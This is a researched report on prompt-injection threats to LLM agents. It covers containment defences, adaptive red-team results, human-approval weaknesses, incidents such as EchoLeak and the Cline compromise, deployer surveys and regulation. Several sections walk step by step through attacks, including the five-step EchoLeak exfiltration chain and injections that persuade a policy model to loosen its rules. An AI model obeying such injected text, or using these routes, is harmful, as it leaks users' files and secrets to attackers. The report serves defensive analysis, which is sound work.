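| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

An agent with labels is therefore more useful than one that asks for approval. This gives a firm a good reason to adopt labels if its assistant already asks before every message, but a weaker one if the firm lets its assistant act alone and accepts the risk.

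On another benchmark, the agent had to upvote a post or add a comment on a website where attackers had planted injections. No attack diverted Prudentia, and it needed no approvals. With each of four models, it completed at least as many tasks as an unprotected agent, which the injected text often confused. These tasks were easy to protect because the agent never had to read other people's posts to know what to do.

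#### When the right action depends on a stranger's text

Requests are difficult when the right action depends on someone else's text. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reads an email and adds a meeting to the calendar if the sender asks for one, and they call such tasks the deepest open problem for these defences. FIDES can handle this case. The quarantined model answers whether the email contains a meeting request, then extracts the date and names into a fixed form, and the planner creates the event without seeing the email. An attacker could add a false meeting but could not turn the request into a payment.

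That works because the developer knew in advance that meetings would come up. If the user says "do what the client asks in this email", no fixed list covers everything clients might request. Prudentia can ask the user to endorse the whole email, after which the software treats it as trusted. For an email with ten jobs, this replaces ten approvals with one. But the user has to read the email carefully, because any injection hidden in it becomes trusted too.

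Benchmarks may also understate the problem. *AgentDyn* (2026) introduced harder tasks in which plans have to change along the way and some instructions in outside content are helpful. Nearly all the defences that had scored almost perfectly on older benchmarks struggled on it. Narisetty and colleagues report that the test included CaMeL and Progent, another external defence, and that both had trouble setting suitable policies and blocked legitimate work.

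### Tests with attackers who adapt

Adaptive attacks broke a dozen published defences that rely on the model or on filters, and Narisetty and colleagues warn that external defences have mostly been tested only against fixed lists of attacks. Fixed lists are probably less misleading for external defences, because rewording a message cannot change the fact that it came from a stranger. The attacker has to find an action that the policy allows, a wrong label, a bug, or a user who approves too quickly, and an adaptive test should look for the same things.

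In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues ran such a test on Progent, which checks every tool call against rules about which tools and values the agent may use. The check is ordinary code, but a language model writes the rules and can loosen them during the task. The researchers targeted that model with an injection that described the harmful action as a routine step someone had already authorised, hoping the model would add it to the rules.

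The new attack succeeded in only 2.6% of cases, while ordinary injections succeeded in 4.2% with Progent and 25.8% without it. The new attack's more polite wording may have lowered its success rate, because it also made the agent less likely to obey. Progent reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

This is weak evidence that Progent is secure. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. No injection succeeded in the office tasks even without protection, so the comparison depends on the banking and chat tasks. The researchers wrote one attack by hand and did not revise it automatically. They did not try an attack computed from the model's weights, or one that uses only permitted tools, which is the most obvious way around a set of rules. They also did not test CaMeL or FIDES. They work for LaunchSafe,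 which is building its own security tools on the same principle.

#### The filter that held

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) used a much more persistent attacker in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. In April 2026 they put three secrets, including a login token, into the system prompt of a chatbot based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second model wrote ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds, keeping the most successful and rewriting them. An early request for a script that contained the prompt leaked only a fragment. When the attacker added that the script needed the real secrets to check whether redaction had worked, the chatbot supplied them.

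Five defences looked fairly good after 25 rounds but failed later. Screening incoming messages failed in round 39, written rules against revealing secrets in round 49, and tags around the user's text in round 84. Ranking the instructions by priority lasted until round 247, and repeating the security rules at both ends of the prompt lasted until round 277. Only output filtering held, alone or combined with the other defences. It uses a few lines of application code to block any reply containing a piece of the system prompt. The researchers count 15,000 attacks on the filter without a leak, although the six runs of 5,000 they describe would make 30,000.

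The perfect score shows that the filter worked as written, but it does not establish that no secrets leaked. The filter and the program that counted leaks both looked for exact pieces of the prompt. If the chatbot had spelled out the token letter by letter or written it in a simple code, both would have missed it, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge.

It also did not cover actions, injections in documents, or conversations that build up over several messages. An output filter would not help our assistant much, because the assistant could leak a contract in paraphrase, and a payment contains no secret for the filter to detect. A developer can protect a login token more simply by keeping it out of the prompt. The paper recommends this too, along with Swept AI, the testing company where most of its authors work.

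How long the defences took to fail is the more useful result, because a test that stopped after 25 rounds would have passed some that failed later. Tests of external defences should be at least as long as these.

### Human approval

Nearly every design so far leaves the difficult cases to the user. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. Willison points out that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing message when jet-lagged.

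Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. If a user sees 50 prompts a day and one in 10,000 is an attack, an attack appears about once every 200 days, and even a careful user would approve almost every prompt.

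A controlled test is more worrying. Hyrax, a site for developers, reports that Anthropic showed testers 1,053 dangerous commands and they caught 143, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did not get worse over time. Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer the classifier, because agents get more done when they ask for approval less often. The test also concerned programmers' commands, and a lawyer might find a strange recipient easier to spot than a dangerous line of code. But people would have to catch far more than they did in this test for their approval to be a reliable defence on its own.

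Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. People apparently do pay attention when a question is rare and important enough. A designer could therefore ask the user to approve a plan once, before the assistant opens any mail, and interrupt after that only when a label check fails. The user would see which tools the assistant intends to use, but not the addresses or amounts that the mail will later supply.

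The wording of the approval request also matters. If the assistant displays a stranger's explanation of why a payment is urgent, the attacker is in effect writing the request. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing the labels and origin of the data, which an attacker cannot change. For the stranger's message, the user would see "sends Contract.pdf to an address that may not read it".

### What products do in 2026

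Most limits in major products depend on the type of action the agent takes. Kolluri and colleagues report that GitHub's Copilot Chat lets the agent read without approval but requires approval for other tool calls, and that OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's computer-use agent also ask the user before consequential actions. Because such rules do not track where the data came from, they can require approval for a harmless message and allow a dangerous one without it. ChatGPT's check on information it is about to send to a third party is closer to the policies in FIDES.

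Claude Code has moved away from asking users for approval before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways users avoided the constant requests. They could run the agent in a sandbox, which is safe but needs new settings for each new capability, or switch off permission checks, which is unsafe in most situations. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, in which a classifier decides about most actions, the default for individual and team plans. It remains optional for large companies and API users.

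A classifier is probably better than a user who approves everything, but it replaces user approval, a weak form of containment, with hardening. The classifier in Anthropic's test let through 116 dangerous commands, and an attacker can look for more like them. A sandbox without network access would stop any such command from sending a file out, even if the classifier missed it.

Developers who want firmer limits have had to build them separately for each system. The Agent Control Standard is an attempt to change that. Fogel (2026), whose employer helped write the standard, dates its first public version, 0.1.0, to 27 May. Its creators donated it to OWASP, which announced the donation in September. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes the standard's hooks, which are points where a platform running an agent must let outside code intervene. A firm could therefore write one policy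 and enforce it on agents from several suppliers.

NHIMG, a group concerned with the identities of software agents, describes three parts of the standard. Hooks cover events such as a tool call, a change to the agent's memory or the start of another agent. A trace records what the agent did in formats that security teams already use. A live inventory lists the agent's models, tools and data sources. For the email assistant, the software would compare recipients with readers at the hook before each tool call. The standard provides the hook, but the firm still has to write the policy and label its files. Microsoft publishes a separate Agent Control Specification with the same initials and much the same purpose, so developers may have to support both.

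### What would settle the dispute

A firm could learn most from running two assistants on several weeks of its own mail, one with labels and policies and one without. Containment would pass the test if the protected assistant completed, say, 95% of the tasks the other did, asked for approval only two or three times a day, few enough for people to read each request, and withstood attack. The attackers would know every policy, have their own copy of the product and months to work on it, and be free to misuse any permitted tool, mislabel data and deceive the user. They would succeed if a file reached anyone outside its list of readers, or if money moved without an authorized person deciding to move it. If they kept failing, the argument for holding back would be much weaker for that use, even though the model itself would still be easy to fool.

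None of the published results meets that standard. CaMeL comes closest on usefulness. It solved 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for the undefended agent, but the benchmark used simple tasks and fixed attacks.

How useful an assistant remains within limits will probably depend on the type of work. In AgentDojo, the right steps depended on outside text in only 5% of office tasks but in 44% of banking tasks. Researchers wrote those tasks, and a real inbox may contain many more requests like "please do what the attached letter says". If the proportions are roughly right, a firm can let an assistant summarise mail, look up files and answer known clients within limits that don't get in the way much. But if an assistant's job is to pay whatever invoices arrive, the policy that protects the money also blocks most of the job, so deploying it within limits amounts to not deploying it.

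## Harm recorded in deployed systems

Tests show what attackers could do to an assistant, but a firm deciding whether to let an assistant search its files also wants to know how often real attackers succeed. Public records contain far fewer successful prompt injections than the tests might suggest. OWASP had to deal with this mismatch when it first used incident data in 2026.

### How OWASP counted

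OWASP collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm involving AI. It then built classifiers and used them to identify 6,639 records (86%) with enough detail to sort. Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to affect its decisions.

The incident data counts for 25% of the ranking and the practitioners' vote for 75%. Suppose each source scored every risk from 0 to 10. A risk's combined score would be

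0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents.

If prompt injection scored 10 in the vote and 0 in the incident data, its total would be 7.5, still above a risk that scored 7 in both. If the incident data counted for more than 30%, prompt injection would rank below the other risk. These scores are invented, but they show how much a ranking can depend on the weights. OWASP's project leaders wanted the data to be able to move an entry when the vote and the data differed widely, without letting one year of noisy data outweigh the practitioners' votes.

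Prompt injection ranked high in the vote but would not make the top ten on incident counts alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident data, which Invicti calls the widest gap on the list. The vote and the incident data agreed closely on sensitive information disclosure.

The records describe different kinds of event. A vulnerability database lists flaws, many of which researchers find and suppliers fix before any criminal uses them. A database of AI harm lists events that hurt someone, including many without an attacker. A simple count gives an unused flaw the same weight as the theft of a client's files. The data supports the claim that failures with no attacker are common, but not Mend.io's conclusion that they are the most expensive, because a count of incidents does not measure their cost.

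Classification can also hide prompt injections. When a stranger's email makes an assistant forward a contract, the firm may report only that a contract leaked. Anyone classifying that report would file it under sensitive information disclosure, and the injection would go uncounted.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a researchers' demonstration against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email, chats and files. Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, published it in June 2025, after Microsoft had repaired the flaw. The victim did not have to click on anything or even open the attacker's email. The attack had five steps:

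1. The attacker sends an employee a long email that touches on many subjects the employee might later ask about. This makes Copilot's search likely to retrieve part of the email along with the company's own documents.
2. The attacker words the instructions as if they were meant for the employee and never mentions AI. Microsoft's filter for injected instructions lets them through.
3. The employee asks Copilot an ordinary question on one of those subjects. The model reads the email, picks out the most sensitive information in front of it and adds it to the web address of an image.
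4. Copilot normally removes outside links from its answers, but it misses this one because the attacker used a less common way of writing links. The employee's browser tries to load the image automatically.
5. The browser accepts images only from approved servers. The attacker therefore routes the request through a Microsoft Teams service that is on the approved list and fetches outside addresses on request. The service passes the information to the attacker's server.

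The attack combined prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and improper output handling. It also exploited the retrieval store, which mixed an outsider's text with internal documents. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and said it knew of no affected customers. It fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers did not need to install anything.

The fix blocked this route but could not stop models from following instructions in email. Two months later, Michael Bargury showed that an image URL could carry stolen keys out of ChatGPT in much the same way. EchoLeak has an entry in the main public vulnerability database, so a count like OWASP's could include it even though it apparently harmed nobody.

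### The unauthorised release of Cline

In February 2026 an unknown person published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding agent popular with programmers. The attack probably began with prompt injection.

Cline's developers had set up an agent based on Claude to sort users' bug reports on GitHub. Anyone could file a report, and the agent could run commands. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found that an attacker could make the agent install a package containing the attacker's code by putting an instruction in a report's title. The agent did not have the keys for publishing new versions of Cline, but it shared a store of temporary files with the program that did. The attacker's code could therefore replace some of the files that the program would later load.

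Khan told Cline about the flaw at the start of January, got no answer and published his findings on 9 February. Cline then quickly removed the bug-sorting agent. It also tried to cancel the exposed keys, but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February someone used a key that still worked to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. According to Khan, another person had found his test of the attack and used it against Cline.

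The unauthorised version installed a second agent, OpenClaw, on the programmer's computer. People downloaded this version roughly 4,000 times in the approximately eight hours it was available. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, so the attack did much less damage than it would have done with software that steals passwords. Cline withdrew the version, cancelled the right key and stopped relying on a long-lived key to publish new versions.

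Prompt injection, excessive agency and a supply chain compromise all contributed to this incident. An agent that sorts bug reports has to read text from strangers, but it does not need to run commands. If the agent had only been able to choose a label for each report, a malicious title could at worst have caused it to choose the wrong one. A database that recorded only the outcome would list this as one more compromised package, since that was the part the 4,000 downloaders saw.

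### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

Much of the alarming news about agents concerns demonstrations. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within about ten days in July 2026. One team, from Manifold Security, attacked Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension.

Claude for Chrome has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. The extension did not check whether a person had made the click, so another extension could forge one with six lines of code. Claude would then read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, or critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking" mode, in which Claude reads them silently.

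The attack exploited an ordinary programming error and needed no hostile text. The agent's extension did not check whether a click came from the user or from a script. Browsers already provide this information, so a developer can add the check in ordinary code. The harm came from how much the agent could read once it started. The attack requires the victim to install a malicious extension first. Some malicious extensions can already read web pages directly, so the forged click is most useful to one that lacks this permission.

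### Attacks carried out with AI's help

Criminals also use language models as tools, and reports often group these crimes with attacks on LLM applications. The largest loss in this section came from such a crime. According to Claw Times, attackers used Claude and related tools against Mexican government agencies from late December 2025 into January 2026. They used the tools to automate finding weaknesses and writing code to exploit them, and exposed about 150 gigabytes of tax and voter data.

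The two groups differ in whether the attack would have worked if the victim had not used an LLM application. In the Mexican case it apparently would have. Anthropic's safeguards failed to stop the attackers from using Claude, but no limit on an agency's own email assistant would have protected the tax records. In the Cline case, a stranger could not have attacked by filing a bug report if Cline had not used an agent to sort the reports.

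OWASP does not always distinguish attackers' use of AI agents from flaws in deployed applications. Claw Times takes the case from an OWASP round-up of eight incidents in early 2026, which lists it under excessive agency and sensitive information disclosure. Excessive agency normally means that an application has more power than its owner's task needs, but the attackers' agent did what its users wanted. If such cases were classified the same way for the 2026 ranking, some of the support for excessive agency's rise to third place comes from attacks that tighter permissions on the victim's systems would not have prevented.

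### Injection attempts on the open web

Attempted attacks are easier to find than successful ones, because anyone can search web pages for hidden instructions. Google's security researchers searched a large public archive of web pages and reported the results in April 2026. Most of the injections they found were pranks, attempts to promote a site or requests for AI agents to stay away. A smaller number were meant to steal data or destroy files, and few of those were sophisticated. The number of malicious injections grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

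That increase shows the trend but not the risk to any particular user, which also depends on how many agents visit those pages and how many follow the instructions on them. A web archive also contains no email, so it cannot show how many hostile messages reach an assistant's inbox.

Ordinary companies also plant injections. In February 2026, Microsoft described websites with a "Summarize with AI" button that opened the visitor's assistant with a prewritten prompt. The prompt asked for a summary and also instructed the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies, apparently intended to get the companies recommended more often in later conversations. Microsoft counted attempts, so its figures do not measure how many assistants stored the instruction or how many people bought something as a result.

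*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were also developing tools for indirect injection against AI agents. This is evidence that some criminals expect such attacks to be profitable, but not that the tools have caused harm.

Security companies also publish counts of the attacks their products have blocked, and these counts need more careful interpretation than the results of a web search. Suppose a filter scans 100 million pages, of which 1,000 contain a real injection. If it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless pages, it also raises about a million false alarms. A company that reported every alarm as a blocked attack would exaggerate the true number about a thousandfold. Counts also depend on how a company treats copies. One hidden instruction in a website's template may appear on 50,000 pages, and the company can count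 it as one attempt or as 50,000.

### Why the record contains so few prompt injections

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". In its report, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP argues that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Advait Patel gave ReversingLabs a similar explanation for the low count and took it as a sign that the defences work.

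The explanation is plausible, but the count alone can't confirm it. Practitioners could have defended ranking prompt injection first whether the count was high or low. At least three other explanations are possible: attackers may have had easier ways in, practitioners may have overrated the danger, or most successful attacks may never have reached the databases.

The number of published incidents is roughly

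attempts × success rate × share that someone notices and publishes.

Very different situations can therefore produce the same record. The figures in this table are invented, and every row ends with ten published incidents.

| Explanation | Attempts | Success rate | Successful attacks | Share published | Published incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defences | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 10% | 10 |
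| Easier ways in | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Overrated danger | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| Unseen attacks | 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The first two rows have the same number of successful attacks but lead to opposite forecasts. A firm with strong defences can expect to stay fairly safe if it maintains them. If a firm has had few losses only because attackers were busy elsewhere, its losses could rise a hundredfold or more when they turn to injection, even if its assistant stays the same.

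Defences probably explain some of the low count. The leading models now resist most stock injections, and their suppliers have put a great deal of work into this. But defences are unlikely to explain most of it. In late 2025 adaptive attacks got past all twelve published defences that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested, and in 2026 attackers still broke several open-weight models in nearly every scenario. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's filter. If many capable criminals had been trying, more of them should have succeeded, especially against firms with weaker protection than Microsoft's.

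The evidence better supports the idea that attackers had easier ways to break in than fooling a model. The person who compromised LiteLLM in October 2026 used a key that its developers had forgotten to revoke, and the attackers in Mexico targeted the agencies' ordinary systems. Until recently, attackers also had less to gain from fooling a model. Most LLM applications could do little more than answer questions, so fooling one usually produced a strange answer rather than access to files or money.

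The sceptics' view that practitioners overrated the danger is reasonable for chatbots without tools. More than a billion people use them, and the public record contains few serious losses from injected text. Their view is less convincing for agents that can act, because people have much less experience with them. In the Cline case, an agent that sorted bug reports became a likely route to thousands of programmers' computers within a few months of its introduction.

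Nobody knows how many attacks go unnoticed. If an assistant follows instructions in a malicious email and forwards a contract to an attacker, the user may see only a normal summary, and the original file stays where it was. Even if someone discovers the leak a year later, investigators can trace it to the email only if the firm has kept a log of what the assistant read and did.

On this evidence, attackers' lack of effort probably explains more of the low number of recorded incidents than OWASP allows, and missing reports explain some of the rest. The record is therefore a poor guide to what will happen when firms give agents new permissions, because most of the incidents date from a period when few agents had those permissions and few criminals had tools for attacking agents.

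### What would reveal the true rate

A new European rule will add some information about attacks. *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) explains that since 11 September the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn their national response team within 24 hours when attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in a product, and to send a fuller notification within 72 hours. Fines for failing to comply can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

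The act covers products and does not govern how a firm deploys an agent. The manufacturer of the email assistant has to report a flaw in the product as sold if criminals use it. But if a law firm connects an assistant with no such flaw to every client's files and a stranger gets it to send one out, the loss may come from the firm's own settings, and the rule may not apply. A manufacturer could also argue that a successful injection is a known limitation of all language models and not a flaw in its product. The rule would not have required a report on EchoLeak either, since nobody is known to have exploited it.

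Reports would be more useful if they recorded how the attacker got in separately from what the victim lost. The Cline report would then list prompt injection as the suspected entry point and an unauthorised release as the result. Each report should also record whether there was an attacker at all, whether the victim's own LLM application took part, what the agent had permission to do and which protections were on. With these details, researchers could remove cases like the Mexican one from the count and check whether limits had held where firms used them.

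Incident reports leave out failed attempts. Suppliers could publish how many prompt injections their filters detect per million emails or web pages, after checking a random sample of the detections by hand to estimate how many are false alarms. With their customers' consent, they could also review a random sample of sessions in which an agent read outside text and then took an action. This would catch some attacks that the filter missed and the user didn't notice. If strong defences explain the low number of reported incidents, these reviews should find many attempts and very few successes.

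Researchers could also measure harm directly by setting up 1,000 decoy email accounts with ordinary commercial assistants. Each account would hold a fake contract containing a login that raises an alarm when anyone uses it. If there were no alarms in a year, the true rate for similar accounts would probably be below 0.3% a year (three divided by 1,000, at 95% confidence). If there were 20, the rate would be around 2%. The decoys would mostly detect attacks that criminals send to everyone, because someone who wants a particular law firm's files has no reason to email an invented firm.

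## Whether deployers apply the known protections, and who could make them wait

Spending caps, ownership checks and labels on data protect a firm only if someone sets them up. Estimates of the share of firms that have security measures for AI range from about a quarter to nearly two-thirds, depending on whom the researchers asked and what they counted. In all of these surveys, firms report on their own security and nobody inspects their systems.

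### What firms say they do

The most representative figures come from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an official study for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Interviewers questioned 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. Of these, 21% had adopted some AI tools, and another 10% were adopting them or actively considering it. Across both groups, 24% had security practices for managing AI risks, 38% planned to introduce some within 12 months, and 31% had no plans.

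The 24% is hard to interpret. It could include both a firm with a one-page rule against pasting client data into chatbots and one that limits which files its agents can open. Its denominator also includes firms that had not started using AI and had less reason to have such practices, so the share among users may be higher.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports more favourable results. In its survey, the share of organisations that assess the security of AI tools before deploying them rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. The 64% consists of 40% that repeat the assessment periodically and 24% that do it once. Differences in company size probably explain much of the gap between this survey and the British one, since the Forum's respondents include employers with more than 100,000 staff, whereas more than half of the businesses in the British sample have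 fewer than ten.

IBM's latest annual study examined 602 organisations, all of which had had a data breach. Only 40% used access controls on their AI models and data, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) adds that 46% secured the credentials that agents and other software use in AI workflows, and compares the use of several other protections with the previous year.

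| Protection | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Strict approval before deploying AI | 45% | 38% |
| Finished policy on AI governance | 37% | 32% |
| Regular audits for AI tools that staff use without permission | 34% | 29% |
| Adversarial testing | 22% | 25% |

None of these surveys covers inventories directly. The audit figures come closest, since a firm that never looks for unapproved tools can't have a complete list. Most of IBM's figures fell, but IBM studies different organisations each year and does not choose them at random, so the decline may not be real. IBM also sells products that control access to AI. The Forum's figures rose over roughly the same period, and neither survey is good enough to establish a trend.

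About one in five organisations in IBM's study had a security incident involving an AI model or application. Of those, 92% lacked proper access controls on their AI, compared with about 60% of the whole sample. The difference suggests that access controls prevent some incidents, although people may also judge their controls more harshly after an attack.

### The review of 100 agents

*AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) scored 100 commercial and publicly available agents on their documented default settings and on published evidence about their security. In June 2026 Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) used a figure from this review in its headline, reporting that only 11% of agents "survive a single hostile document". The reviewers did not get that figure by sending documents to the agents and counting how many resisted.

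Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* defines an agent's attack surface score, from 1 to 10, as its exposure to hostile input. The defence score, from 0 to 15, gives up to three points each for input filtering, isolation, control over actions, output filtering and monitoring. The 11% are the agents that scored at least 5 for attack surface and at least 7 for defence.

| | Defence below 7 | Defence 7 or more |
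|---|---|---|
| Attack surface 5 or more | 40% | 11% |
| Attack surface below 5 | 16% | 33% |

In total, 44% of the agents reached the defence threshold. The headline figure leaves out the 33% that are well defended and also less exposed, even though lower exposure is a point in their favour.

An agent could reach the threshold and still fail to resist an attack. It could get three points for monitoring, two for isolation and two for control over actions, for a total of seven, without having any filters. A well-protected agent could also fall short, because a control earns full marks only if outsiders can verify it from public evidence. Neelou and colleagues found such evidence for just 17% of the defence points they awarded. The publisher, Adversa AI, sells security services for agents, so it benefits if buyers are worried.

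The review by Neelou and colleagues is more useful as a description of what suppliers ship. It counted 98% of the agents as having Willison's full "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to take outbound action. It also found that the controls that would contain an agent are often off by default, optional or available only to customers who pay more.

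Coding agents and agents that operate a computer had the largest attack surfaces and the weakest defences. Eugene Neelou told Help Net Security that these self-serve products usually bypass a company's purchasing checks (*Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar*, 2026). If so, companies are least likely to review the agents that most need it.

### Why firms deploy early

Firms often give competition as the reason. In Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), 90% of leaders said they were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate or govern them, which the researchers attributed to competitive pressure. The survey, supported by the data security company Rubrik, also found that 98% of organisations had already had a disruptive incident involving an agent, a share so high that it must include many minor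 incidents.

Even without competitors, a firm may gain by deploying too early, because it gets the benefits at once while its customers bear part of any loss. Suppose the email assistant saves a law firm £60,000 of staff time a year. Each year there is a 2% chance of a leak that would cost the firm £500,000 and its clients £4 million. Limits on the assistant would reduce the chance of a leak to 0.2% but reduce the saving to £50,000. The table uses these invented figures to show the expected result for one year.

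| | Saving | Firm's expected loss | Clients' expected loss | Firm's net gain | Net gain for firm and clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | £0 | £0 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Assistant without limits | £60,000 | £10,000 | £80,000 | £50,000 | −£30,000 |
| Assistant with limits | £50,000 | £1,000 | £8,000 | £49,000 | £41,000 |

The firm does slightly better without limits, but the firm and its clients together would do much better with them. If the clients could recover their whole loss from the firm, its expected loss without limits would be £90,000 and it would choose the limits. In practice, a client may never learn how a document leaked, or may not be able to prove what the leak cost.

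Many firms have also had little reason to fear breaches of any kind. The median business in the British survey put the cost of its most disruptive breach or attack at £0, and only one in twenty put it at £4,000 or more. Most of these were phishing attempts, and the figures leave out what customers lost. IBM puts the average cost of a data breach much higher, at $4.99 million, and that of an incident involving prompt injection at $5.89 million. A small firm that judges by its own experience will expect a cost much closer to the British median.

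A business can choose convenience over fixing a known weakness, even when someone objects. An interviewee from a medium-sized retail or wholesale business told DSIT that the firm had adopted new customer management software that did not support multi-factor authentication. The interviewee had pointed this out while the firm was introducing the software, but "it still didn't stop us adopting it".

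### What firms can learn only from use

Supporters of early deployment reply that real use reveals flaws that laboratory tests miss, partly because customers change the product. Neelou and colleagues report that the difference between an agent as shipped and as configured by a customer can be larger than the difference between whole classes of agent. A supplier can test its email assistant for months without finding a fault that appears only when a law firm connects it to an old file server. The attack on Cline similarly relied on how the system was set up, since the bug-sorting agent happened to share temporary files with the program that published new releases.

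An agent may have few known vulnerabilities simply because nobody has examined it. If every firm waited for a product to have a long record of safe use before deploying it, the product would never get one.

These points favor a small trial over a wide launch. Neelou and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow task, proving the controls in production and then expanding. They warn that permissions are much harder to take away later than to add. In a trial, the law firm could connect the assistant to a few closed cases and let it write only to colleagues. The firm would find most configuration faults that way, at much less risk.

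A firm also learns only from the failures it notices. Many agents act under the user's account, so the log will list Alice as the sender of a contract whether she asked the agent to send it or a stranger's email caused it to. The reviewers estimate that 38% of the agents can complete an irreversible action before any monitoring could respond. A firm that wants to learn from early deployment therefore needs to give the agent its own identity and record what it reads as well as what it does. Without those records, the firm exposes its clients to the risk and learns very little.

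### SQL injection as a precedent

Both sides can cite the history of SQL injection. According to David C, people first described the attack in the 1990s. Attacks peaked around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites but few sites had protected themselves. A decade of stolen data then led to better defaults and methods, and the flaw is now rare in websites. The account is brief and gives no attack counts, so the dates are approximate.

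For those who would hold back, the important fact is that more than ten years passed between the first warnings and the peak. Firms could have learned about the danger, but they mostly did nothing until the losses became serious. Prompt injection got its name in 2022, so a similar delay would put its peak in the mid-2030s. One case can't support a forecast, and companies are adopting AI faster than they adopted websites, but this case shows that a flaw can be well known and still get worse for years.

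Supporters of deployment can point out that the web was worth having even while it was insecure. Few people would now argue that shops should have stayed offline until nobody could attack their databases. The flaw also became rare without a ban on websites, and breaches pushed programmers towards safer tools. But much of that progress came through breaches that harmed the people whose data was stolen, and they had no say in the matter.

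The history of SQL injection supports the case for safe defaults. For years, security depended on each programmer remembering to handle every form field correctly, and many forgot. Once the common tools handled input safely by default, even a programmer who had never heard of SQL injection was likely to write a safe page. Protection against several risks on the OWASP list still depends on individual developers, who can already use safe model formats, spending limits and ownership checks but often leave them out. The review of 100 agents suggests that suppliers still ship many controls switched off.

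The comparison with SQL injection is less encouraging for prompt injection, which still has no complete fix. Programmers had one for SQL injection, and the delay was in getting people to use it. Better defaults could limit the damage by switching on a sandbox or a check on recipients for every customer, but the model would still be open to attack. The precedent therefore gives good reason to expect a wave of breaches, but much less reason to expect the flaw to disappear afterward.

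### What the rules require

#### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act could delay a release, but its main security duties do not apply yet. Article 15 will require high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures against data poisoning and inputs designed to make the model fail. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include hiring and credit scoring.

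These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). ComplexDiscovery gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

In David C's example of indirect prompt injection, a recruiter's software uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides an instruction in a CV for the model to approve it for interview. The Act would cover this software, and from December 2027 suppliers of such tools will have to assess whether they meet its requirements before putting them on the market. An assistant that summarises a lawyer's email would normally not count as high-risk, even though a successful attack on it could do more damage.

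The Act gives suppliers considerable discretion. It sets no maximum attack success rate for what counts as "appropriate", and for most Annex III uses the supplier carries out the assessment itself. Under Article 111, the duties generally do not cover systems already on the market when the duties take effect, unless the design later changes significantly, so suppliers have a reason to launch before that date.

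The amendment left some duties in place, including the bans on certain uses of AI and the obligations on general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. Suppliers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them against attacks, but that duty does not cover the application a law firm builds on such a model.

#### Standards and American policy

ETSI, a European standards organisation, has published TS 104 223, a baseline security standard for AI systems. David C matches his advice on prompt injection to it, including logging and limits outside the model. The standard is voluntary, so it can delay a release only if a law or a customer's contract requires a supplier to meet it.

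American work on agent security is also advisory so far. In January 2026 the standards agency NIST asked the public how developers should secure AI agents, but the request binds nobody. In June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory testing of AI for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and said the government should be able to block dangerous systems (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). In November he suggested that a new law could let a federal centre for AI standards decide when a pause is necessary (Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026)). Both proposals concern the most capable models, so they probably wouldn't cover an ordinary company's email assistant.

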